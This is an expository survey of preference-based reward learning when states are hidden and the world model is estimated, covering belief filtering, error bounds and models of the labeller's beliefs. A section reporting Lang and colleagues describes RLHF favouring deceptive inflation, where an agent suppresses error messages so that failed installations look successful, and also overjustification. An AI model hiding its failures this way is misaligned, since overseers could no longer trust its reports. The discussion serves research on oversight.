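# Learning rewards from trajectory comparisons when the state is hidden and the world model is estimated

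## Comparisons, hidden states and beliefs

Reward learning from comparisons is a way to learn what a person wants from a machine without asking them to write it down. The person watches two recordings of behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, a learning algorithm (the learner) fits a reward function, a rule that gives every situation and action a number so that the preferred behaviour tends to score higher. Engineers can then train a robot, a game-playing program or a language model to collect as much of that reward as possible. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

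Recordings often leave out something the reward depends on, although most of the theory assumes they contain all of it. For example, a log may include a machine's alarm lights but not the crack in its bearing. The learner then has to estimate the hidden condition with a model of the environment. It usually has to estimate that model from data too, so mistakes in the model lead to errors in the learned reward. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study this case and bound the effect of such mistakes.

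Spoken dialogue systems show why hidden states matter. The system cannot observe what a caller wants or believes, and speech recognition introduces errors into the evidence it has. In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) report that word error rates were then 15 to 30 per cent in places such as cars and public spaces. They treat the caller's goal and intent as hidden and the recogniser's output as noisy evidence about them, so a request gains credibility when the caller repeats it over several turns. Someone comparing two such dialogues may well care whether the system served the caller's goal, which appears in neither transcript.

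### From choices to a reward

A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of actions and observations of fixed length $T$. A *comparison* is a pair of trajectories with a label $y$, which equals 1 if the person preferred the first and 0 if they preferred the second. $N$ is the number of comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a neural-network reward to their choices. In some domains, people found it easier to compare clips than to give them numerical scores. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach behaviours, such as a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward function by hand.

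People do not choose with perfect consistency, so the learner needs an assumption about how choices depend on reward. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952: the log-odds of preferring one trajectory equal the difference in total reward. If $R(\tau)$ denotes the sum of the rewards along trajectory $\tau$, then

$$
\mathbb{P}\big(\tau^{(1)} \text{ preferred to } \tau^{(2)}\big) = \sigma\big(R(\tau^{(1)}) - R(\tau^{(2)})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.
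$$

If two trajectories have the same total reward, each is equally likely to be preferred. A trajectory whose total is one unit higher has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one whose total is three units higher has a 95 per cent chance. Christiano and colleagues compare the reward to the Elo rating in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

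The formula depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' total rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step therefore changes no prediction when both trajectories have length $T$, and no number of comparisons can recover that constant. The scale of the reward does matter, because doubling every reward describes a person who ranks trajectories the same way but chooses more consistently. The model also implies that the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this held for their raters, so they built in a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random.

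Theorists usually give the reward a simple form in order to prove something about it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take it to be a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and Zolnouri and Cayci do the same. For a delivery robot the features might be the metres covered and the battery charge spent, with weights that express how the person trades one against the other. In symbols,

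$$
r(s,a) = \phi_r(s,a)^\top \mu^\star ,
$$

where $\phi_r(s,a)$ is the list of $d$ feature values for state $s$ and action $a$, and $\mu^\star$ is the unknown list of $d$ weights. Learning the reward now means estimating $\mu^\star$.

With a linear reward the difference between two totals depends on the trajectories through a single vector, the *feature difference* $\phi_i$: the summed features of the first trajectory in comparison $i$ minus those of the second. The Bradley-Terry model becomes

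$$
\mathbb{P}(y_i = 1 \mid \phi_i) = \sigma(\phi_i^\top \mu^\star),
$$

which is ordinary logistic regression with the feature difference as input. The learner picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable, usually within some limit on their overall size.

When the recording includes the states, the learner computes $\phi_i$ by summing the features of the recorded states and actions along each trajectory and subtracting one sum from the other. This does not require a model of how the environment moves between states, though planning with the reward later may require one. Zhu and colleagues use feature sums of this form for sequential problems, and the set-up is still standard. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes the usual offline problem as one in which people compare segments of recorded state-action pairs and the Bradley-Terry model links their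 choices to the summed reward.

### Hidden states, beliefs and the filter

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes an environment whose state the recording leaves out. At step $t$ the environment is in a *hidden state* $s_t$, its true condition, which the learner never sees directly. The action $a_t$ moves it to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The new state gives off a noisy observation $o_{t+1}$ with probability $\Phi(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})$. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce the idea with a robot in an office building whose wheels slip and whose sensors sometimes take a corridor for a corner. (In their version the observation may depend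 on the action too.)

Since the learner cannot know the state, the best it can do is hold a *belief* $b_t$: a probability distribution over hidden states given the actions and observations so far. The *filter* computes the belief one step at a time. It runs the old belief through the transition probabilities to obtain a forecast, multiplies the forecast for each state by the probability that this state would have produced the observation that actually arrived, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. This is Bayes' rule applied step by step:

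$$
b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\Phi(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}{\sum_{s''} \Phi(o_{t+1} \mid s'') \sum_{s} P(s'' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)} .
$$

A belief can change substantially while the observations stay the same. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, the third of which is a goal that looks different from the others. The robot starts in one of the three ordinary cells with equal probability and tries to move east. The move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and walls stop it at either end. If the robot does not see the goal, the probability it assigns to being in the easternmost cell rises from 0.333 to 0.450. If it tries again and still does not see the goal, the probability rises to 0.736. The observation alone does not distinguish the ordinary cells, and the belief changes because the robot combines it with its actions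 and its knowledge of how they work.

With a belief, the learner also doesn't need to store the history. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that given the current belief, "properly computed", no further detail of the history adds information about the current state. The qualification matters because the property holds for the belief under the true $P$ and $\Phi$, and a learner with estimated probabilities cannot assume it.

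Rewards carry over to beliefs by averaging. Zolnouri and Cayci define the features of a belief as the expected features of the state,

$$
\phi_b(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, \phi_r(s,a),
$$

so that the expected reward is $\phi_b(b,a)^\top \mu^\star$, with the same weights as before. The feature difference now sums $\phi_b$ along each trajectory instead of $\phi_r$, and the logistic regression keeps its form. They assume that the person's labels follow feature differences computed with the true beliefs, which is a claim about the person and needs an examination of its own.

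### A machine with an unreliable alarm

In this example, which is not from Zolnouri and Cayci's preprint, a machine is either sound or faulty. The two conditions are equally likely at the start, and at each step the machine switches condition with probability 0.4. After every step an alarm either rings or stays quiet, and it is right 70 per cent of the time in both conditions. The only action is to keep the machine running, so it can be left out of the notation. The example's figures follow from the filter formula with the true probabilities.

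The initial belief in a fault is 0.5, and one step of switching leaves it there. If the alarm sounds, the belief becomes

$$
\frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.70 .
$$

The machine may switch again before the next reading, so the forecast falls to $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$. A second alarm raises the belief to $0.378/0.516 = 0.733$. This is only slightly above 0.70 because the machine may have switched since the first alarm, and even an endless run of alarms would not raise the belief above 0.739.

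If the first reading is quiet instead, the belief drops to 0.30 and the forecast for the next step is 0.46. An alarm at the next step then raises the belief to $0.322/0.484 = 0.665$. The latest observation is the same as in the first history, but the probability of a fault is about seven percentage points lower.

| Readings | Belief in a fault after the first | Belief in a fault after the second | Sum of the two |
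|---|---|---|---|
| alarm, alarm | 0.700 | 0.733 | 1.433 |
| alarm, quiet | 0.700 | 0.335 | 1.035 |
| quiet, alarm | 0.300 | 0.665 | 0.965 |
| quiet, quiet | 0.300 | 0.267 | 0.567 |

Suppose the person dislikes faults. The single reward feature is 1 when the machine is faulty and 0 when it is sound, and its weight is −1. The feature of a belief is then the probability it assigns to a fault, and the last column of the table gives the summed feature of each trajectory. Each belief in that sum uses only the readings up to its own step, so the sum differs from the expected number of faulty steps given both readings. For "alarm, alarm" the sum is 1.433 but the expected number is 1.465, because the second alarm also makes a fault at the first step more likely. The initial 0.5 is common to all trajectories, so it cancels in any difference. The summed feature is 0.467 higher for "alarm, alarm" than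 for "quiet, alarm", so the person prefers the first with probability $\sigma(-0.467)$, or about 39 per cent.

A reward that depends only on the latest observation must give an alarm the same score whatever came before it, so it cannot distinguish 0.733 from 0.665. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the same weakness in choosing actions, where a robot that reacts only to its last observation does the same thing in every place that looks alike. Summing over the trajectory helps somewhat, since "alarm, alarm" contains one more alarm than "quiet, alarm", but it does not help when two trajectories contain the same readings in a different order. An observation-only reward gives "alarm, quiet" and "quiet, alarm" identical totals whatever scores it assigns, so it predicts that either is equally likely to be preferred. The belief-based totals differ by 0.069. This difference depends on scoring each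 step by the belief held at the time, as the filter does. Revising the first belief after the second reading would make the expected number of faulty steps exactly one for both trajectories.

The gap of 0.069 is small enough that it would take many comparisons to notice. It is small because this machine switches so often that old readings lose their value. If the machine switched with probability 0.05 instead, the belief after an alarm would be 0.832 if the previous reading was also an alarm and 0.523 if it was quiet. History matters most in environments that change slowly, where a mistaken belief also tends to last longer.

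Replacing the belief with the most probable state would not solve the problem either. "Faulty" is the most probable state after both histories that end in an alarm, so the difference between them is lost again. Christiano and colleagues recognised the limitation in their set-up, where the reward depends on the current observation and action or, in the Atari games, on the last four observations. For partially observable environments, they suggest a reward that depends on the whole sequence of observations, modelled with a recurrent neural network. This approach needs no explicit belief, but the network must learn from data what the filter derives from $P$ and $\Phi$.

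### From model error to reward error

The calculations above used the true switching probability and the true reliability of the alarm. A real learner has a *learned model*, that is, estimates of the transition and observation probabilities. Write $\Theta$ for the parameters of the learned model and $\Theta^\star$ for those of the true one. The trouble then spreads in a fixed order:

$$
\Theta \neq \Theta^\star \;\Rightarrow\; b_t^{\Theta} \neq b_t^{\Theta^\star} \;\Rightarrow\; \tilde\phi_i \neq \phi_i \;\Rightarrow\; \tilde\mu \neq \mu^\star .
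$$

These arrows indicate how an error ordinarily travels. In special cases it may cancel along the way.

The *belief error* is the total-variation distance between the beliefs that the two models give on the same history. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across states, which for the machine equals the absolute difference between the two probabilities of a fault. The filter takes its own previous output as input, so each step carries forward the previous error and adds a new one. Whether the total stays bounded over a long trajectory depends on how quickly the environment and the observations reduce the influence of old beliefs.

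Beliefs enter the reward only through the features. The *exact* feature difference $\phi_i$ uses true beliefs, and the *perturbed* one $\tilde\phi_i$ uses learned beliefs. The distance between them is at most proportional to the total belief error along the two trajectories, so a small average error can add up to a large total when $T$ is large.

In the last step, the learner runs its logistic regression on $\tilde\phi_i$, the only features it has, while the labels depend on $\phi_i$. If the learner overestimates how reliable the alarm is, its beliefs are too close to 0 and 1, and the feature differences it computes between noisy and quiet trajectories are too large. The person's choices have not changed, so the regression fits them by shrinking the weight, and the learner underestimates how much the person minds faults. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the learner more confident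 in the wrong weight.

Randomness in the labels averages out over many comparisons, but model error distorts the inputs, and therefore the estimate, in the same way every time. So Zolnouri and Cayci keep separate terms for the two in their bound, and a larger $N$ does not directly reduce the term for model mismatch. Reducing that term requires a better model or some other source of accurate beliefs.

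Under full observability, none of these links exists. If a technician had recorded the machine's condition at every step, a trajectory's feature would be its number of faulty steps, and even a learner with a very wrong model of the alarm would count them correctly. The only remaining source of error would be noise in a limited number of labels. Zolnouri and Cayci present their result as an extension to partially observed settings and do not claim to outperform methods that have access to the state.

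### What the guarantees promise

A *finite-sample guarantee* is an error bound that holds with a stated probability for a given amount of data. Its general form is

$$
\mathbb{P}\big(\|\tilde\mu - \mu^\star\| \le \varepsilon(N,\delta)\big) \ge 1-\delta ,
$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the user of the guarantee accepts and $\varepsilon(N,\delta)$ is an explicit function of the number of comparisons. Older results in statistics often promise only that an estimate approaches the truth as the data grow without limit, which tells someone with 500 comparisons very little. Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee of the finite-sample kind for the fully observed case, in which the error falls with the square root of $N$: four times the comparisons, half the bound. The norm in such results usually weights each direction by how much the comparisons vary along it. This is hard to avoid,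 as data in which two trajectories never differ in battery use cannot reveal what the person thinks about battery use.

Such a guarantee can be correct but useless. If the learner knows in advance that $\mu^\star$ lies within a ball of radius $r_\mu$ and picks its estimate from the same ball, the ordinary distance between the two cannot exceed $2r_\mu$, even without data. A bound of $2r_\mu$ or more on this distance is therefore *vacuous*. Whether a bound is vacuous depends on its constants as well as the rate at which it shrinks, so one needs to know both.

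A *local guarantee* holds only if the estimate starts, or already lies, close to the truth. Such guarantees are common when the states are hidden, because the fit of a model to the data can then have several peaks, and a method that improves the fit step by step may stop at the wrong one. Zolnouri and Cayci's analysis is local. Their procedure for learning the POMDP needs a preliminary estimate in a neighbourhood of the true parameters, and their bound on belief error covers learned models in such a neighbourhood. They suggest that spectral and moment-based methods could supply the preliminary estimate. The learner still cannot confirm that the estimate is close enough by measuring its distance from the true parameters, because those are unknown.

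## What the person is assumed to judge

A label records only which trajectory the person preferred. To estimate $\mu^\star$ from labels, the learner needs an assumption about what the person was judging, and different assumptions can produce different weights from the same labels. Zolnouri and Cayci choose one of several assumptions in the literature, and their guarantee applies only to people whose judgments fit that assumption.

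### Four accounts of a label

Suppose two people compare logs from the machine with the unreliable alarm. A technician opened the machine after every step and knows when it was faulty. An analyst has only the alarm readings. If the technician's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, they depend on the true hidden states:

$$
\mathbb{P}(y=1 \mid \mathbf{s}^{(1)}, \mathbf{s}^{(2)}) = \sigma\big(G(\mathbf{s}^{(1)}) - G(\mathbf{s}^{(2)})\big), \qquad G(\mathbf{s}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t).
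$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the sequence of hidden states behind a trajectory, and $G$ is its *return*, the total reward it really earned.

The analyst cannot compute $G$ and has to estimate it. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that labels follow the expected reward under the exact beliefs, and so depend only on the exact feature difference $\phi_i$:

$$
\mathbb{P}(y_i=1 \mid \phi_i) = \sigma(\phi_i^\top\mu^\star).
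$$

It is a strong assumption that the analyst has the same record as the learner and chooses between trajectories as if they had run the filter without error.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, let the person be wrong. The person sees a sequence of observations $\mathbf{o}$ and forms a belief $B(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{o})$ about the whole sequence of states. This can be any probability distribution, whether or not Bayes' rule would produce it. If the scale of the reward absorbs the person's consistency, the model is

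$$
\mathbb{P}(\mathbf{o} \succ \mathbf{o}') = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\mathbf{s}} B(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{o})\,G(\mathbf{s}) - \sum_{\mathbf{s}} B(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{o}')\,G(\mathbf{s})\Big).
$$

They also assume that the person has no changing internal state, such as a mood, that affects the answers.

A recording usually stops before the activity does, and a person may judge it partly by what they expect to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add that expectation to the return:

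$$
\mathbb{P}(y=1) = \sigma\Big(\big[G(\mathbf{s}^{(1)}) + V(s_T^{(1)})\big] - \big[G(\mathbf{s}^{(2)}) + V(s_T^{(2)})\big]\Big).
$$

$V(s_T)$ is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come after the last state, and it may be badly wrong.

| What labels depend on | What the person must know | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|
| True hidden states | The states | The states, or their distribution given the record |
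| Expected reward under exact beliefs | The learner's record and the true model | The exact beliefs |
| Expected return under the person's beliefs | Only what they see | What the person saw and what they believe on seeing it |
| Return plus expected future reward | The states | The states (it fits $V$ along with the reward) |

Zolnouri and Cayci's assumption can fail even for a person who reasons perfectly. Someone comparing two finished recordings can use later readings to revise earlier beliefs, which the filter does not do. Lang and colleagues' formula allows for this hindsight because $B$ covers the whole sequence at once.

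### Averaging rewards and averaging choices

The technician and the analyst can disagree systematically even if the analyst makes no mistakes. Suppose that, given the two logs, the true return difference is +4 with probability 0.75 and −4 with probability 0.25. The expected difference is 2, so the analyst prefers the first trajectory with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. The technician knows which case has occurred and prefers the first trajectory with probability 0.982 in one case and 0.018 in the other. Over many such pairs, the technician's preference rate is

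$$
0.75 \times 0.982 + 0.25 \times 0.018 = 0.741 .
$$

This calculation and the ones below for the machine are not in Zolnouri and Cayci's preprint.

A learner that expects an analyst's labels but receives the technician's will interpret 0.741 as log-odds of 1.05, only about half the expected return difference of 2. More of the technician's labels won't help, because 0.741 is the rate they converge to. The shortfall arises because $\sigma$ levels off near 0 and 1. Once the difference reaches 4, the technician's choice is nearly certain and a larger difference could hardly change it, while the analyst's expected difference keeps growing in proportion.

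The problem nearly disappears when the returns differ little, because $\sigma$ is almost a straight line over small differences, and it grows as people care more about the hidden state. If the returns differ by ±0.4 instead of ±4, the analyst's log-odds are 0.200 and the technician's are 0.198. In the machine example, suppose both compare "alarm, alarm" with "quiet, quiet". If a faulty step carries a penalty of 1, the analyst prefers the first with probability 29.6 per cent and the technician with probability 31.1 per cent. If the penalty is 5, the probabilities are 1.3 and 19.4 per cent, and a learner that fits belief features to the technician's labels infers a penalty of about 1.65.

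Sometimes the two people even favour different trajectories. If the return difference is +10 with probability 0.3 and −2 otherwise, its expected value is 1.6. The analyst then chooses the first trajectory 83 per cent of the time, while the technician chooses it 38 per cent of the time. Multiplying all the weights by a constant cannot correct this, because the preference has changed sign.

A learner that knew its labels came from a technician could average choice probabilities instead of rewards. For each comparison it would compute

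$$
\mathbb{P}(y=1 \mid \text{both records}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(G(\mathbf{s}^{(1)})-G(\mathbf{s}^{(2)})\big) \,\big|\, \text{both records}\big].
$$

This requires the distribution over entire state sequences given the complete records, which is more than the filter provides. The problem is also no longer an ordinary logistic regression, and its likelihood may have several peaks.

Lang and colleagues find the same average in a case where the learner knows the states but not what the person saw. The learner can therefore measure only a choice probability averaged over the person's possible observations. They treat this averaging as a linear operation and show when the learner can undo it. If the operation loses no information, the learner can recover the choice probability for each pair of observation sequences and then convert it into log-odds. Taking log-odds of the averaged probabilities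 would repeat the error in the example above.

### What unlimited comparisons leave undecided

Lang and colleagues ask which return functions would still be possible if the learner had enough labels to know every choice probability exactly. In their setting, unlike Zolnouri and Cayci's, the agent in training sees the full state and only the person's view is limited.

They arrange the person's beliefs in a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, with a row for each observation sequence and a column for each state sequence, so that $\mathbf{B}G$ lists the return the person expects on seeing each observation sequence. A second matrix $\Gamma$ turns a reward for individual states into a return for each sequence. Since $\sigma$ is one-to-one, the choice probabilities fix all differences between entries of $\mathbf{B}G$, and nothing else about $G$ affects the choices. A return function $\tilde G$ therefore fits all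 the choices exactly when

$$
\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma ,
$$

where $c$ is a constant. The kernel, $\ker\mathbf{B}$, contains the changes in return that average to zero in the person's mind whatever they see. The image, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, contains the changes that some reward function can produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the return function up to a constant, which does not affect which policy is best.

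One example shows how harmful the ambiguity can be. An agent installs graphics drivers and then the CUDA software package, and the person reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation produces the same log with or without it, so the person's choices depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. If the person considers them equally likely, the learner could add 100 to the reward for success with errors suppressed and subtract 100 from the reward for success without suppression. No choice probability would change, but an agent trained on that reward would suppress errors.

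A limited view does not always have this effect. In another example, the log looks the same whether the agent installs the NumPy package quietly or skips it. But returns are sums of rewards for individual states, and the learner can use other logs to determine the rewards that make up the return from skipping. Once the learner knows that return, it can infer the value of a quiet installation from the person's reaction to the ambiguous log.

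These results depend on the learner knowing $\mathbf{B}$. For example, suppose a log leaves the person 50 per cent confident that a task succeeded, and success is worth 4 and failure 0. The person's choices reflect an expected return of 2. A learner that believes the person was 80 per cent confident divides 2 by 0.8 and concludes that success is worth 2.5. The choices about this log fit both explanations equally well. Lang and colleagues describe a modified training procedure that recovers the return function up to the ambiguity, but its loss function includes $\mathbf{B}$.

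Zolnouri and Cayci avoid the problem by assuming that the person's beliefs are exact. If that is false, a more accurate learned model does not help. Suppose the analyst thinks the alarm is right 90 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 70. After a single reading, the analyst's belief in a fault is 0.9 or 0.1, a gap of 0.8, while the exact belief is 0.7 or 0.3, a gap of 0.4. A learner with a perfect model uses the smaller gap to explain the analyst's strong preference, so it estimates that the analyst minds faults twice as much as they really do. The bound includes a term for error in the learner's beliefs but none for error in the person's.

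### When noisy observations help

Lang and colleagues find a case where noise removes the ambiguity. Without noise, every state gives a fixed observation. If some state sequences then look identical, there are more state sequences than observation sequences, so $\mathbf{B}$ has more columns than rows and the person cannot detect some changes in return. The NumPy example avoids ambiguity only because no reward function can produce those changes.

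Noisy observations can still carry information about every state. Lang and colleagues assume that there are as many possible observation sequences as state sequences, that the person applies Bayes' rule, and that the person's prior gives every state sequence a nonzero probability. Under these assumptions, $\mathbf{B}$ is invertible exactly when different distributions over state sequences always produce different distributions over observations. If $\mathbf{B}$ is invertible, the person's choices determine the return function, even if the learner does not know what the person saw.

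The machine's alarm meets the condition. Its observation probabilities form the matrix

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix},
$$

whose determinant is 0.4. A learner could in principle work back from choices based on this alarm to the value of a fault. It could not do so with a perfectly reliable alarm that gave the same signal for a harmless fault and a dangerous one, unless other trajectories separated the two.

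This advantage is guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited data. An alarm that is right 51 per cent of the time also passes the test, with a determinant of 0.02, but the person's expectations would barely differ between logs, so the learner would need a very large number of labels. The result also assumes that the person knows the observation probabilities well enough to apply Bayes' rule, so it does not cover an analyst who overrates the alarm.

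### Two failures from ignoring the person's view

Standard RLHF does not account for what the person could not see. Lang and colleagues show that, if the observations are deterministic, it learns the return the person *expects* after seeing the observations from a trajectory. Training therefore maximises what they call $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average return of a policy $\pi$ as the person judges it, rather than the true average return $J(\pi)$.

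The difference between the two splits into an average overestimation and an average underestimation by the person:

$$
J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^{+}(\pi) - \bar E^{-}(\pi).
$$

If the policy that training selects does not maximize $J$, and a truly optimal policy does not maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$, then the selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal one. The left-hand side is therefore larger for the selected policy, so the person overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy increases overestimation and looks better as a result, and *overjustification* when a policy reduces underestimation but earns less true return. Their theorem states that the selected policy must do at least one of these.

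Both occur in the CUDA example. Installing the drivers earns 1, and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the failure. If installation succeeds half the time, the true expected return is 3.5 for an honest attempt and 3.0 for one that suppresses errors. But if a person who sees a silent log assigns only a 50 per cent probability to a hidden failure, the attempt that suppresses errors appears to have an expected return of 4.5, and standard RLHF selects it. With these rewards, that probability would have to exceed five-sixths for training to favour the honest attempt.

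Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. Suppose installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should install the drivers and stop, which gives a return of 1. A person who is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure values that behaviour at −4.4. Training then selects an open attempt at installation, with an expected return of −2.5, because a visible failure looks better to that person than a silent log.

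Lang and colleagues also trained a learner that took the person's beliefs into account. In four test cases with a simulated person, this learner found the optimal policy three times, while standard RLHF never did. It failed in the one case where ambiguity remained, apart from a success that Lang and colleagues attribute to luck because ambiguity remained there too. The test was easy in other respects, because the learner received the true $\mathbf{B}$ and exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sequences.

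### A belief model that is slightly wrong

Nobody will know $\mathbf{B}$ exactly, so it matters whether small mistakes in it stay small. Lang and colleagues prove that they do when there is no ambiguity. Let the learner use $\mathbf{B}+\Delta$, where the norm of $\Delta$ is at most a sufficiently small $\rho$, and choose the return function that best reproduces the person's expected returns. If $M$ is the restriction of $\mathbf{B}$ to returns that some reward can produce, then

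$$
\|\tilde G - G\| \le \rho\,\|G\|\;Q\big(\|(M^\top M)^{-1}\|,\,\|M\|\big),
$$

where $Q$ is a polynomial of degree 5. The error shrinks in proportion to $\rho$, and a bound on the loss from following the resulting policy comes with it.

How reassuring this is depends on $Q$. Its first argument becomes very large if the problem is close to ambiguous, meaning that some change in return barely alters what the person expects. The theorem also assumes exact choice probabilities, so it does not give the number of labels the learner needs. Zolnouri and Cayci address the number of labels but require the person's beliefs to be exact. Neither result covers a person with slightly wrong beliefs who gives a few thousand labels.

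The size of $\mathbf{B}$ is another obstacle. For the two-state machine and a log of 50 steps, it has $2^{50}$ columns, about a million billion. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider it unrealistic that people form beliefs over entire state sequences. They suppose instead that people think in features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. A trajectory $\tau$ has true feature strengths $\lambda(\tau)$, and someone who sees $o$ believes the strengths to be $\epsilon(o)$. With a list $R_\Omega$ of values for the features,

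$$
G(\tau) = \lambda(\tau)^\top R_\Omega, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \epsilon(o)^\top R_\Omega ,
$$

where $G_{\mathcal O}$ is the return as the person judges it. For the machine, $\epsilon(o)$ is a single number: how many faulty steps the person thinks there were. Lang and Forré recall a simulation in which evaluators sometimes thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. A learner that knew of this mistake could assign the approval to grasping, which the evaluators did want.

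The learner can recover $G$ if the person's feature beliefs across all observations span every combination of features possible in the environment. Lang and Forré call such a belief model *complete*. They then allow the learner to use an inexact model. A model *covers* the true one if it can represent every return function the true one allows, along with the corresponding feedback. A model that is both covering and complete can replace the true one when the learner infers the return. Its features may differ from the person's, provided a linear translation between the two sets is consistent with the person's beliefs.

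Covering provides a different kind of tolerance from the bound with $\rho$. It lets a learner use a richer or differently organised description of what the person thinks, but a model with the right features and slightly wrong numbers may fail to cover the true model. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pre-trained models to build covering belief models, but call this proposal preliminary.

### Judging how a trajectory will continue

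The accounts so far assume that people judge only the recorded part of a trajectory. Marklund and Van Roy use a small grid to show why people may also consider what would happen afterwards. A robot has to reach some treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. Trajectory A goes one step to the left, and trajectory B goes two steps towards the treasure. The rewards sum to −1 for A and −2 for B, so a model based on recorded reward alone predicts that people will tend to choose A. But a person who thinks the left side is a dead end will prefer B, while one who thinks the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, will prefer A.

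The learner must not treat a person's expectations about what follows a recording as goals. A chess player who only wants to win may prefer recordings in which the opponent loses a queen, because that makes winning more likely. A learner that explains these choices by recorded reward alone will assign reward to capturing queens in itself. Marklund and Van Roy note that the rewards learned in Christiano and colleagues' experiments did anticipate later rewards, which suggests that real labels reflect such expectations.

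Knox and colleagues proposed an earlier remedy, which scores each action by its *advantage*. This is zero for an optimal action and otherwise negative, by the amount the action falls short of acting optimally from the same state. Recovering rewards from advantages requires assuming that the person understands the environment. If the person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, a learner with a correct model of the grid will infer a large reward at the left edge. With the extra term $V$, the learner can attribute the preference for the left edge to the person's expectations and leave the reward unchanged.

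Marklund and Van Roy support this separation with a theorem based on two axioms. First, the person's preferences over complete futures follow some reward function. Second, the person prefers one unfinished trajectory to another exactly when they prefer the futures they imagine following from it, where the imagined future eventually stops depending on its starting point. Under these axioms, some pair $(r,V)$ explains the choices between unfinished trajectories, and the $r$ in any such pair expresses the person's preferences over complete futures. The person's beliefs shift every reward by the same constant and otherwise affect only $V$. The constant cancels when the trajectories being compared have equal length.

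Fitting $V$ also loses little generality. Marklund and Van Roy show that the learner still recovers a suitable reward if people judge by recorded reward alone. Their theorem assumes that states are visible, so it does not cover hidden states, where $V$ would have to depend on the person's belief at the end of the recording.

In the machine example, ignoring what the person expects after the recording ends can greatly inflate the inferred weight. Suppose the person expects the machine to run indefinitely without repair, and each trajectory has a single reading, with beliefs after an alarm and after a quiet reading that differ by 0.4. If the machine switches condition with probability 0.4, the expected number of later faulty steps differs by 0.1, so a learner that ignores later steps infers a weight 1.25 times too large. If the switching probability is 0.05, the later difference is 3.6 and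 the inferred weight is ten times too large. Zolnouri and Cayci's feature difference covers only the recorded steps, so it leaves out these expectations.

### Beliefs about the agent

What happens after a recording also depends on who is acting. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but dangerous for a poor one. Someone who approves the cliff road because they believe the trained car will drive perfectly may teach a mediocre car to take that road and drive off the edge.

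Their preference model therefore replaces the optimal driver with the one the person imagines. If $\pi_b$ is the imagined policy and $A^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than what that policy would do on average, then

$$
\mathbb{P}(\tau^{(1)} \succ \tau^{(2)}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}\big(s_t^{(1)},a_t^{(1)}\big) - \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}\big(s_t^{(2)},a_t^{(2)}\big)\Big]\Big),
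$$

where $\alpha$ measures the person's consistency and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The model is close to Marklund and Van Roy's. If the environment is deterministic and the person understands it, each advantage equals the reward plus the change in expected future reward. Without discounting, these changes add up to $V(s_T) - V(s_0)$, and for two trajectories with the same starting state the difference in scores is the same in both models. They part company when the person misunderstands the environment, since the advantages then contain the person's mistakes.

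Dandekar and colleagues also ask what labellers ought to believe. They define the ideal belief as the one whose labels produce the best trained policy from a fixed set of pairs. With unlimited noiseless labels and an agent that can represent any policy, labellers should assume the agent will act optimally. With a finite set of pairs or a limited agent, that belief may not be ideal. In one small decision problem, a risky action leads to a state from which the agent may win or lose. A labeller should prefer the safe action if the agent would lose more than half the time, even though an optimal agent would always win. The paper bounds how much return the trained policy loses, based on how far the labeller's belief is from the ideal. In simulations that varied this distance directly, the beliefs closest to the ideal usually gave the best policies.

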